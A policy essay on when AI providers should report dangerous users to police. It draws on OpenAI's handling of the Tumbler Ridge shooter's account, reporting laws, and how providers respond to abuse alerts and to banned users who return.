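On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated systems flagged conversations involving gun violence and staff reviewed them. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt people, its test for contacting police, and told the police about the account only after the shooting.

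OpenAI's log, detector and reviewers had all worked. If there was a failure, it came when OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone. McKesson had likewise blocked opioid orders without reporting them. A person who intends to harm others can still do so by other means after being banned from one product.

A report might not have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns and had once taken guns, which they later returned. They might have connected the warning with what they already knew, or decided that violent writing from months earlier was not enough to act on.

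OpenAI changed its practice within weeks. It told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for going to the police and would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to improve its detection of banned users who return. After the shooter's name became public, the company had found a second account of the shooter's that its systems had missed.

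Looser criteria also cause harm. In the invented example, a provider that reported all 10,100 flagged accounts to the police would report a hundred innocent people for each malicious one. Some of the innocent people would be writing crime novels, and others would be in distress and might stop confiding in anyone if an officer came to the door. Police who received too many reports might also miss the important one. A provider should therefore have people review each case before it goes to the police, and the report should explain what worried the reviewers.

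### Who has to report, and to whom?

The clearest legal duty to report concerns child sexual abuse. US law requires online providers to report apparent abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as apparent abuse, even for customers with zero retention, so that staff can review and report them. AWS may also store such images and report them to the center. The duty works partly because the law specifies who receives the reports and because the image is usually the evidence.

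The providers' policies cite no comparable duty to report a customer who seeks help with hacking, a biological weapon or a shooting. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that serious risks such as threats to life could justify human review despite the company's commitment to privacy. OpenAI can interpret and revise that company principle, as it did after Tumbler Ridge.

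Some laws come close to requiring AI companies to report customers' violent conversations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it covers incidents such as losing control of a model, so a customer's violent conversations wouldn't normally count. European Union law requires online hosting services to notify the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, though it is debatable whether this covers private conversations with a chatbot.

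A broader reporting duty would need a narrower standard than "suspicious". Distributors and the DEA argued for decades over what made an order suspicious, and conversations are much harder to classify than orders. A duty limited to credible threats to life and serious attempts at mass harm would not affect most users. Reports would also need to go to different recipients depending on the threat, since local police can visit a potential gunman but can do little with evidence of foreign espionage.

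### After the alert

A provider can close an account within seconds, but deciding to close it can take much longer. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of GTG-1002's campaign. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Waiting is sometimes justified, because an investigator who closes the first account at once may never find the others. But the attack continues while the investigator watches, and Anthropic had no legal deadline for ending it.

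Cloud companies often begin by asking the customer for an explanation. AWS may suspend a customer that doesn't reply or that breaks its rules, and Google Cloud may suspend one that doesn't address the problem or whose abuse is severe. Neither policy sets a deadline for the reply. A registrant that discovers a theft of opioids must tell DEA within one business day. A similar deadline would be reasonable for a provider that has confirmed an attack on an identifiable victim, such as a hospital, but less reasonable for an unreviewed flag, which is wrong 99 times out of 100 in the invented example.

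Closing an account also achieves little if the same person can open another, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. To recognise someone it has banned, a provider has to keep some record of that person long after it has deleted other users' conversations. Anthropic can keep classifier scores for up to seven years, which allows for such a record, but it may also keep the scores of people it flagged by mistake for just as long.
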